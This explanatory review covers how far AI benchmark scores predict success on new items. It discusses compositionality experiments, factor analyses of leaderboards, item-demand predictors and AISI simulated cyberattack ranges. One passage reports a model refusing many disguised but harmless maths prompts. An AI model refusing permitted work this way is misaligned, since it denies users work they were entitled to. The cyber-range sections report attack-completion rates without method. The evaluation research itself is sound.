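Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that suitable training can make a neural network systematic, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many tiny artificial languages whose phrases stand for rows of coloured discs. One word might mean a blue disc, and another might mean "repeat the previous colour three times". In each training case, the network is given some phrases with their meanings and has to produce the meaning of a new phrase. Because the words change meaning from one language to the next, the network can't memorise their meanings and has to work from the examples. One colour word appears in the examples only by itself, so any phrase that uses it with another word is a new combination. Lake and Baroni described their best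 network as perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on 100 more phrases, generated at random in the type of language that Lake and Baroni had used for their main evaluation. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. On the other 24, its success depended on the assignment.

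Their main example is a phrase that means, in effect, "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour the network has seen only by itself. "Surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "after" reverses the order of the parts on either side of it, so the answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments, although it succeeded when all three colours in the phrase were blue. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but not another. However, the all-blue answer is six blue discs, so a mistake about their order would not show, and the results on the 100 random phrases are better evidence than this comparison.

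Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed details that should make no difference. For the same phrase, accuracy was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised both figures but left a large difference. Finally, they changed the rules of the language. All the rules in the original training produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably produce four, even though its training had included three and five.

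A separate critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 original test languages used the same combination of rules as at least one of the 100,000 training cases, ignoring the names of words and colours. A high score could therefore come partly from remembering these combinations. Even so, when the researchers repeated the test, the network answered only 41% to 54% of the questions correctly on its three hardest languages.

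Lake and Baroni could reply that certain phrases are ambiguous, and that accepting a second reading of the red and blue phrase raises the network's success from 46% to about 70%. People might also stumble over some of the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested no people, but they doubt that humans would show the same pattern, and it would be surprising if a person who had learned to repeat something three and five times couldn't repeat it four times. The network is also small and built for a single task, so its mistakes are weak evidence about today's general-purpose models. The only such model that Goodale and Mascarenhas mention is GPT-4, now long out of date, which got 58% in Lake and Baroni's own tests. The dispute also shows the risk of testing any model on a small set of items, since a network that looked perfect on its makers' evaluation got a quarter of the random phrases from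 the same type of language wrong every time.

### Old problems with new numbers

A milder form of recombination keeps the structure of a problem and changes only its names and numbers. For GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and generated 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. In a harder variant, adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. They interpreted the results as evidence that models match patterns and do not really reason.

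The finding about names and numbers weakened on re-evaluation. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with statistics that don't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. The re-evaluation did not include the variant with the irrelevant clause, so that result still stands for the models of the time.

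Changing the names and numbers in a problem barely affects recent models' accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, ran 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, which scored 97.9% on the original versions and 96.6% on the altered ones. It got the original right and the altered version wrong in 18 cases, and the reverse in five. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on 684 programs, using the original inputs and ten altered inputs for each. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 99% on both, while most open models did slightly worse on the altered inputs. The small GPT-5 Nano was more robust to the changes than the stronger GPT-5.2.

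A harder test adds a second skill to the mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) disguised problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or interleaving the words of two problems. The prompt explained each disguise, so a model had to decode the text and then solve the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly managed this, but some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly because it refused many of the disguised prompts, which would lower its score however good its mathematics was.

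In other cases, skill in one situation doesn't carry over to a similar one. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests for four models. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and changed formatting. All four could recognise that a question lacked essential information or relied on fabricated evidence, and they declined to answer. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer anyway. None of the four was a frontier model by 2026. An evaluator who knew about this weakness could test for it, because questions with impossible premises form a recognisable category.

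A model can do arithmetic correctly without using a general rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced correct arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern and together push the network towards the right answer. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), disabling these neurons severely damages a model's arithmetic but does comparatively little damage to many of its other abilities. An evaluator with a complete list of the heuristics could work out which sums they cover and extrapolate from that. Nobody has such a list, and some neurons that affect the answer fit no heuristic that researchers have identified. Heuristics could still produce consistently correct answers, since enough overlapping ones could cover every sum up to a given size. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the network clearly computed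 the middle step in some of their two-step tasks and seemed to go straight to the answer in others, but which route it took was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). Knowing the type of mechanism therefore doesn't justify extrapolation unless the evaluator also knows which cases it covers.

### Reinforcement learning and new combinations

Some of the best evidence that models can learn to recombine skills comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this with the Countdown puzzle, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, A × B × C + D. The researchers used these patterns to separate two kinds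 of novelty: longer puzzles and new patterns of the same length.

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. One experiment excluded the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extends it, such as A/(B + C) + D. The model learned to produce the missing patterns anyway. Before this training, it could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so it mainly learned to tell when a pattern would work.

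The training also carried over to longer puzzles. The models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles, depending on model size. These figures are lenient because they count a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The models produced most five-number patterns at least once well before they could produce them reliably. This unreliability is a serious problem for users who need the first answer to be right, but much less serious for those who can check the answers and try again.

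Failures on Countdown also followed a rule. Models did best when splitting the numbers into two equal groups and worst when writing a pattern such as A/(B − C/D), where they have to commit to the division before working out the divisor. The smallest model was right 88% of the time on patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another, and 61% on patterns that divide a single number by an expression containing the other three. For the largest model, the figures were 91% and 80%. The unevenness is therefore fairly systematic, since a tester who knew the shape of a solution could make a fair guess at the chance of success.

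*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its tasks involve data structures, the lists and trees in which programs store information. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task strings several insertions and deletions together. The researchers trained one copy of a model on single steps and another on combined tasks. Training on single steps transferred poorly to combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved performance on single steps. The pattern appeared in models from three families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

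The difference was greatest when the model had to work through separate branches and then merge their results. Every version was nearly perfect on the single steps of these tasks. On complete tasks, the copy trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as problems grew longer. The copy trained on complete tasks did much better, but it also declined sharply with length.

A fully systematic model would lose some accuracy on long tasks too. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a task with 30 independent steps succeeds 0.98^30 = 55% of the time. He and colleagues offer this compounding of errors as one explanation, and it applies to any long chain of steps, including those in a cyberattack. But compounding alone seems unlikely to take accuracy almost to zero. Accuracy on a 30-step task would fall below 1% only if each step failed about 15% of the time, which doesn't fit with near-perfect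 single steps. Their other explanation is that a model trained only on single steps has had no practice with the intermediate states that arise in a long task.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has had no practice at combining them. Yuan et al., cited by He et al., used reinforcement learning to teach a model to apply text-editing functions one inside another. *Select and Improve* (2026) found otherwise with chains of algebra problems. When the model's earlier training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to harder ones. Without any such chains, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the problems separately. The results may differ because of what the models had encountered before reinforcement learning. Park et al.'s models, for instance, could already write the held-out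 patterns before it began.

Training method affects how well a model recombines skills, even when the tasks are the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for the final answer were less biased towards combinations common in their training data than models taught to reproduce a correct answer piece by piece. He et al. likewise found that models trained to imitate worked solutions did well on problems of the trained size but poorly on larger ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better. If this is generally true, reinforcement learning narrows the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations, which makes test scores a better guide to untested cases.

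### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments use small models because researchers can control what a small model learns. They rarely know exactly what was in a frontier model's training data, so they can't be sure that a given combination is new to it. Invented tasks help because a model can't have memorised the answers, so success is good evidence of real recombination. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* described the rules of invented languages to models without giving any example sentences, and for every rule at least one model clearly followed it.

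Failure on an invented task is harder to interpret, because invented material may lack connections that ordinary knowledge has. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching made-up facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed questions that joined two of these facts but could answer questions that joined one of them with a fact they already knew, so tests that used only made-up facts would have underestimated them.

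Failure rates measured in small models also can't be assumed to hold for large ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on a simple two-step question. The text gave three people's birth years, followed by three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then asked for a birth year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added background text. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when Greenblatt supplied the facts in the prompt, though the two tests differ in their details.

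Experiments on small models are still enough to disprove the claim that skill at the parts guarantees skill at the whole in every model. They also help identify causes, because researchers can train two copies of a small model differently and compare them, as He and colleagues did. But only tests on frontier models can show how large the gap is in those models, and the existing tests all have limitations. Greenblatt required immediate answers, which few users do, and GSM-Symbolic changes little more than names and numbers. Khandelwal and Pavlick confirmed that the models had the component skills and allowed written reasoning, but the reasoning models they tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now several generations behind the strongest models.

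## Statistical studies: can scores predict success on new items?

Public leaderboards offer broader evidence than recombination experiments, which cover a few skills at a time. Across hundreds of models, those that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others. This seems to count against the argument that models' competence is unsystematic. If skill were tied to particular items, it would be odd for the models that are best at chemistry questions to also be best at following long instructions. A simpler explanation is that models differ in a general ability that every test draws on. An evaluator who could measure that ability would have good grounds for extrapolating.

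### The general factor

Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people's test results in 1904. Psychologists study it with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unseen quantities that could account for a table of correlations. In the simplest version, each score has two parts:

score of model i on benchmark j = λ_j × g_i + remainder.

Here g_i is the model's level on the shared factor, and λ_j, the "loading", is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. If scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The researcher estimates the loadings from the observed correlations, and adds a second factor if a single factor can't reproduce them.

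For language models, the first factor is very strong. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Zhu reviews earlier studies with similar results. Ilić and Gignac reported an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models, and Kearns found a single factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation on another leaderboard. Researchers agree less about the smaller factors. Burnell and colleagues counted three factors in all and Maimon and colleagues counted eight, partly because they used different rules for when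 to stop extracting factors.

A general factor can appear without a general ability, however. If a publisher lengthened every chapter of a phrase book in each new edition, later editions would have more of the sentences a traveller needs in restaurants and at railway stations. Scores on a restaurant test and a railway test would then be strongly correlated across editions, even though each sentence was a separate entry.

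Something similar may be true of language models, because developers tend to improve everything at once. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor, and in older studies the factor correlated with model size. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, as the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu points out that the trend contains real progress and is not just an artefact, but improvements to the phrase book are real progress too.

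### One capability or many

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools over many steps. Buyers want to know whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something the academic ones miss. Zhu tried to answer this in two ways and got opposite results.

The structural test was whether the four would form a factor of their own after the trend over time was removed. They did not, and the data supported only one factor under a rule that Zhu set in advance.

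Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Summarising them by three factors raised this to 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would be likely to produce. So the benchmarks contain some structure that a single index misses. Most of the academic benchmarks showed the same gain, so it isn't specific to paid work.

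Zhu's explanation for the disagreement is that with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be strong to stand out from noise, whereas a slight improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The predictive result held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods built on decision trees. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors each time, so the test doesn't show whether academic scores alone would predict the economic ones.

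The 77% matters more for extrapolation than the four points in dispute. A model's scores on eleven benchmarks can predict its average on a twelfth fairly well. But the formula for that prediction comes from other models' scores on the twelfth, so it can't be used for a job that nobody has turned into a test.

### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, has a more modest proposal for what they can establish. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are broken but fixable. According to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but absolute scores don't, even when the datasets are similar.

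On the rebuilt ImageNet test, models scored lower but kept the same order. ImageNot is a more extreme case. It is a collection of noisy web data that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the designs were retrained for the new data, this result doesn't show how a finished model will perform on new data without retraining, which is what a law firm that buys one to handle its contracts wants to know.

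Rankings also carry over less well when the new images come from a different kind of source. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on six datasets that were not scraped from the web, and on many of them the correlation was weak. A model's average accuracy on the other five datasets generally predicted its accuracy on the remaining one better than its ImageNet score did. The average added information beyond the ImageNet score for five of the six datasets, while the ImageNet score added information beyond the average for only two.

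Language models can rank differently even on related tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. When the researchers gave every model some reinforcement learning on each task before scoring it, the two rankings became much more similar. Apparently, the models had differed in their familiarity with each kind of question as well as in mathematical ability. Training models on a task before testing them gives a fairer comparison of what they could do, but ordinary users get the models without that training, so the less consistent rankings may be the relevant ones for them.

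### The same averages with different items

All these results concern averages over many items. The table shows why even a perfect correlation between averages may give no information about performance on single items. In it, four hypothetical models take a five-item benchmark and then a second benchmark with different items.

| Model | Items passed if difficulty decides | Items passed if skill is scattered | Score on this benchmark | Score on the second |
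|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 60% | 60% |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% | 80% |

The correlation between the two benchmarks is 1 in either case. If difficulty determines which items a model passes, anyone who knows the order of difficulty and the model's score can predict its result on every item. If skill is scattered, exactly two of the four models pass each item, so all items are equally hard. In that case, model D, the best of the four, fails an item that B and C pass. An evaluator can predict that D will fail one item in five, but cannot predict which one it will fail.

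Item response theory gives a way to place real results between these extremes. In a common version, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its "discrimination", meaning how sharply success depends on ability. With a = 1, a model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and one that is 2 units below passes 12% of the time. As a grows, the outcome approaches certainty on either side, which is the first pattern in the table. Fitted to the scattered pattern, the formula would give all five items the same difficulty. It would then reproduce each model's average and say nothing about where the failures fall.

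Ability in this sense differs from accuracy. Jo and Wilson note that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items that differ in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. A more serious limitation for extrapolation is that the usual method estimates an item's difficulty from the results of models that have already tried it, so evaluators need another way to judge a new item's difficulty in advance.

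### Rating what an item demands

The most ambitious attempt to predict success on new items is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what an item demands of whoever answers it, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which rises with the time a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is higher the less likely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or online. They also use a separate number for how hard the right answer is to guess.

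For example, a question might be about where Sally will look for a marble that she left in a basket and Anne moved while Sally was away. It could get a rating of 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o produced almost 290,000 ratings for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

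The researchers then ran 15 models on all the items and computed an ability profile for each model. To measure ability in natural science, they took the items at each level of that scale and dropped any with a higher level on another scale, so that natural science would be the main obstacle. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. That model still failed some items below 4.3 and passed some above it. The researchers repeated this procedure for every scale, giving each model a profile of 18 numbers that doesn't depend on how other models performed.

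A profile alone allows rough predictions. If there were only four scales, a model with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained one forest for each model, using the item ratings and the model's passes and failures. Each forest could then estimate the model's probability of success on an item that was not in its training data.

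They measured its performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model passed than to a random item the model failed. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The researchers compared the forest with two other predictors. One used a standard numerical summary of the item's words, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question.

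| Predictor and models predicted | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned language model, average of 15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summary, average of 15 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The probabilities from the demand ratings were also well calibrated, meaning that models succeeded on about 70% of the items given a 70% chance of success. The typical error was 1 percentage point on new items from known tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

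These results are good evidence against the most extreme form of the unsystematic view. If failures had no pattern, no predictor could reach 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. Some apparent patchiness in skill must come from differences in difficulty that nobody had measured. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the study by one of the institutions behind it, reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. Researchers who used different tests could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether such a model can reason.

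The AUC is easy to overinterpret, though, because it rises when the items come from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 40% on another, and each task supplies half the items. A predictor given only each item's task would reach an AUC of 0.77. The 63 tasks in the study range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so part of the 0.84 probably comes from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

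The AUC also drops for o1, the strongest model in the study, from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their 20 benchmarks leave too many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few very hard items. They hypothesize that a fuller set of items would make predictions as good on new benchmarks as on known ones. Unsystematic skill would also limit the AUC, since two items with identical ratings get the same prediction even if the model always passes one and always fails the other. Grading mistakes, poor ratings and randomness in the model's answers would limit it too, and the AUC doesn't distinguish between these causes.

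*Nature* published a later version of the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft puts the method's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For comparison, GPT-4o passed 71% of the items in the 2025 version, so always predicting a pass would have been correct 71% of the time.

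### Weaker results from other predictors

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a slightly earlier study by several of the same researchers, found much less predictability. It tried to predict the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using twelve simple predictors trained for each model on the wording of the questions. Most predictors performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUC near 0.7. General Scales may have found more predictability partly because it used better predictors and partly because its items came from 20 benchmarks rather than one.

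PredictaBoard also measures how many items are left when a user withholds those on which the predictor expects the model to fail and accepts no more than a given share of errors on the rest. The researchers call this remainder the "predictably valid region". With 20% errors allowed, the best pairs of model and predictor could keep a good share of the items, which isn't surprising because the best model was right 75% of the time without any filtering. The region shrank drastically at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. The regions were smaller still when the researchers applied predictors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

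Simple predictors set only a lower limit on how predictable success is. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with results from 3,811 models on 9,523 items in five benchmarks. Its system, SkillEval, is a neural version of the cognitive diagnostic model. A language model named the skills each item needs, and a program merged 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. SkillEval then estimated each model's mastery of each skill from its results. Three human judges checked 780 of the skill-item pairings and accepted 84% by majority vote.

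When the researchers held out a fifth of the items, SkillEval's predictions of models' average scores correlated at 0.989 with the actual averages. For single held-out items, the AUC was only 0.72. That figure pools all the models, so a predictor can raise it just by distinguishing strong models from weak ones. In the scattered column of the table above, a predictor that uses only each model's average has a pooled AUC of 0.75.

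A further experiment tested how much a model's own answers improve predictions beyond what can be inferred from the items. The researchers took 200 models that were new to SkillEval and calculated the AUC within each one. Before it had any of a model's answers, SkillEval gave every model the same profile, but the AUC was already 0.68 because SkillEval could infer something about the items from their text. After 7,618 of the model's answers, the AUC was 0.69. Over the same range, the typical error in predicting the model's score on a benchmark fell from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. The answers therefore helped considerably in predicting how many items a model would pass but hardly at all in predicting which ones, although a better method might extract more from them.

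In the paper, the strongest model failed 38% of the held-out items, and for almost all of them, at least one much smaller model succeeded. This is weaker evidence of scattered skill than it looks, because with thousands of models in the pool and many multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses alone would produce many such cases. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 156 items from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with open answers.

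The hardest test excluded two benchmarks, MuSR and IFEval, entirely from training. MuSR requires several steps of reasoning about a story, such as using alibis and motives to work out who committed a crime. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. On the two combined, SkillEval's AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than chance.

Arda and colleagues tested the benchmarks separately by letting SkillEval choose a model for each question. On MuSR, this gave 47.0% accuracy, about the same as always using the strongest model (46.7%) but below the 54.4% SkillEval reached on held-out items when its training included MuSR. On IFEval, accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 43.7% for random choice and 73.1% for the strongest model. The skill profiles therefore transferred to MuSR only in the sense that using them did no harm, and they did not transfer to IFEval at all.

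Missing skills explain some of the failure, since 14 of the skills that IFEval needs never appeared in the remaining training items. But only 23% of IFEval items involved an untrained skill, and most of the others should have been predictable if having the listed skills were enough. This resembles small models' failure to recombine skills, but it could equally mean that the 100 skills are too coarse, or that the program misjudged the difficulty of items so unlike its training items. Zhou and colleagues made much better predictions on new benchmarks using ratings of general demands, so SkillEval's method is at least partly responsible for the failure.

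### Rare and harmful cases

The evidence that scores predict success weakens as the question becomes more specific. Evaluators can often tell which of two models will do better if the new test resembles the old one. They can also forecast a model's average score on a benchmark that other models have taken. This works well when the new items come from the same source, as SkillEval's correlation of 0.989 shows. For a single item, evaluators can predict success better than chance if they know how demanding the item is, but they will make many mistakes.

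None of these studies tested predictions of rare or harmful behaviour, for which a predictor would need to do more than perform well on ordinary items. Suppose that one request in 1,000 leads a model to do something harmful, and that a predictor can separate those requests from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, the figure for General Scales on known tasks. If the predictor's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the requests that lead to harm means also flagging about 45% of the rest. Out of a million requests, that is 900 correct warnings and roughly 450,000 false alarms.

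Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. An error of 4 percentage points is tolerable when estimating whether a model will succeed 60% or 80% of the time, but it is far too large for deciding whether the chance of a dangerous success is 0.1% or 1%. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that very low error rates are crucial where AI could cause a catastrophe, and that their predictors left almost no valid region at those rates.

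Their framework could use safety scores instead of correctness scores, and Zhou and colleagues propose adding scales for tendencies that matter to safety, but neither group did so in these studies. The items were mostly short questions with one right answer. The researchers tried to predict individual answers only for models up to o1, which are far behind the current frontier. Zhu's leaderboard includes recent models and tasks with many steps, but only as average scores. A developer who wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous operation has to test for that more directly.

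## Dangerous skills: separate tasks, whole operations and trials with people

Causing severe harm usually takes many different skills. An attack on a company's computer network may involve dozens of steps on several machines, and one failed step can stop it. Making a biological weapon would take planning, supplies and laboratory work as well as knowledge. But the cheapest evaluations of dangerous capabilities test one skill at a time, with questions or short tasks that a program can mark.

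Tests of separate skills can overstate or understate the danger. A model that passes all of them may be unable to carry out an operation that needs the skills together. A model that fails some may still carry out the operation, perhaps by avoiding its weak points, trying again after a mistake, or getting help from a person who has the skill it lacks. Researchers have therefore added simulations of whole operations and trials in which some people work with a model and others without one, though both cost more.

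### How success rates multiply

Errors compound over the steps of a long attack. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole operation succeeds with probability p^n. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes a 32-step operation 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. On a test of 100 separate steps, the 95% and 98% models would differ by only about three answers.

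These figures are for one attempt per step. If the model notices each failure and can try once more with the same chance of success, its overall chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. A test that marks only the first answer doesn't measure this ability to recover.

Failures at different steps may also be linked. Suppose a model understands the network well in half of its runs, where it succeeds at 99% of the steps, and misunderstands it in the other half, where it succeeds at 81%. Its average is still 90% per step, but it finishes 36% of its runs, nearly all of them runs in which it understood the network. Links between failures can also make finishing less likely, because one unnoticed early mistake may spoil everything that follows.

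For the same average success rate per step, a model is less likely to finish an operation if its success rate varies between steps. A model that always succeeds at the first 31 steps and succeeds at the last one 10% of the time averages 97% per step, but it finishes only 10% of the time. If all the steps were equally hard for it, a model with the same average would finish 40% of the time.

Prediction is hardest when a model's failures are fixed. Suppose a model can never do one step in ten, and there is no pattern to which steps those are. It can then complete about 3% of 32-step operations every time and the other 97% never. A second model might instead have about a 3% chance of completing any operation each time it tries. An attacker who made 100 attempts at one target with the second model would have a 97% chance of at least one success, while repeating a failed operation with the first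 model would achieve nothing. But an attacker who didn't care about the target could try 100 different ones and do equally well with either model.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on single tasks and on whole cyberattacks. In a single task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. For whole attacks, AISI builds artificial networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

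In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

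Putting the single-task rate into the formula for long chains would have predicted a chance of success of about one in 24,000 (0.73^32). Most steps in the simulation must be much easier than an expert-level task, and a model that fails at a step can often try again. An evaluator therefore can't use a single-task score as the success rate per step, even when both tests cover the same field.

The average number of completed steps is a better guide. If all steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, the average would be

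p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p).

Solving this for p gives a success rate per step, and from that the share of runs a model should finish. The table applies the calculation to four results on The Last Ones. Two come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

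| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Implied share of runs finished | Runs actually finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

By this calculation, Mythos Preview succeeded only about two percentage points more often per step than Opus 4.6, but that halved the error rate. All the models finished fewer runs than their averages imply. With ten runs each, chance could explain any one of the shortfalls, but a plausible common cause is that some steps are much harder than others and runs tend to stop there.

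A hard early step can also hide what a model could do in later steps. Mythos Preview didn't finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns systems that control physical equipment. But AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking the control systems. A newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

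Both networks lacked active defenders, and their builders had planted a route through them. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

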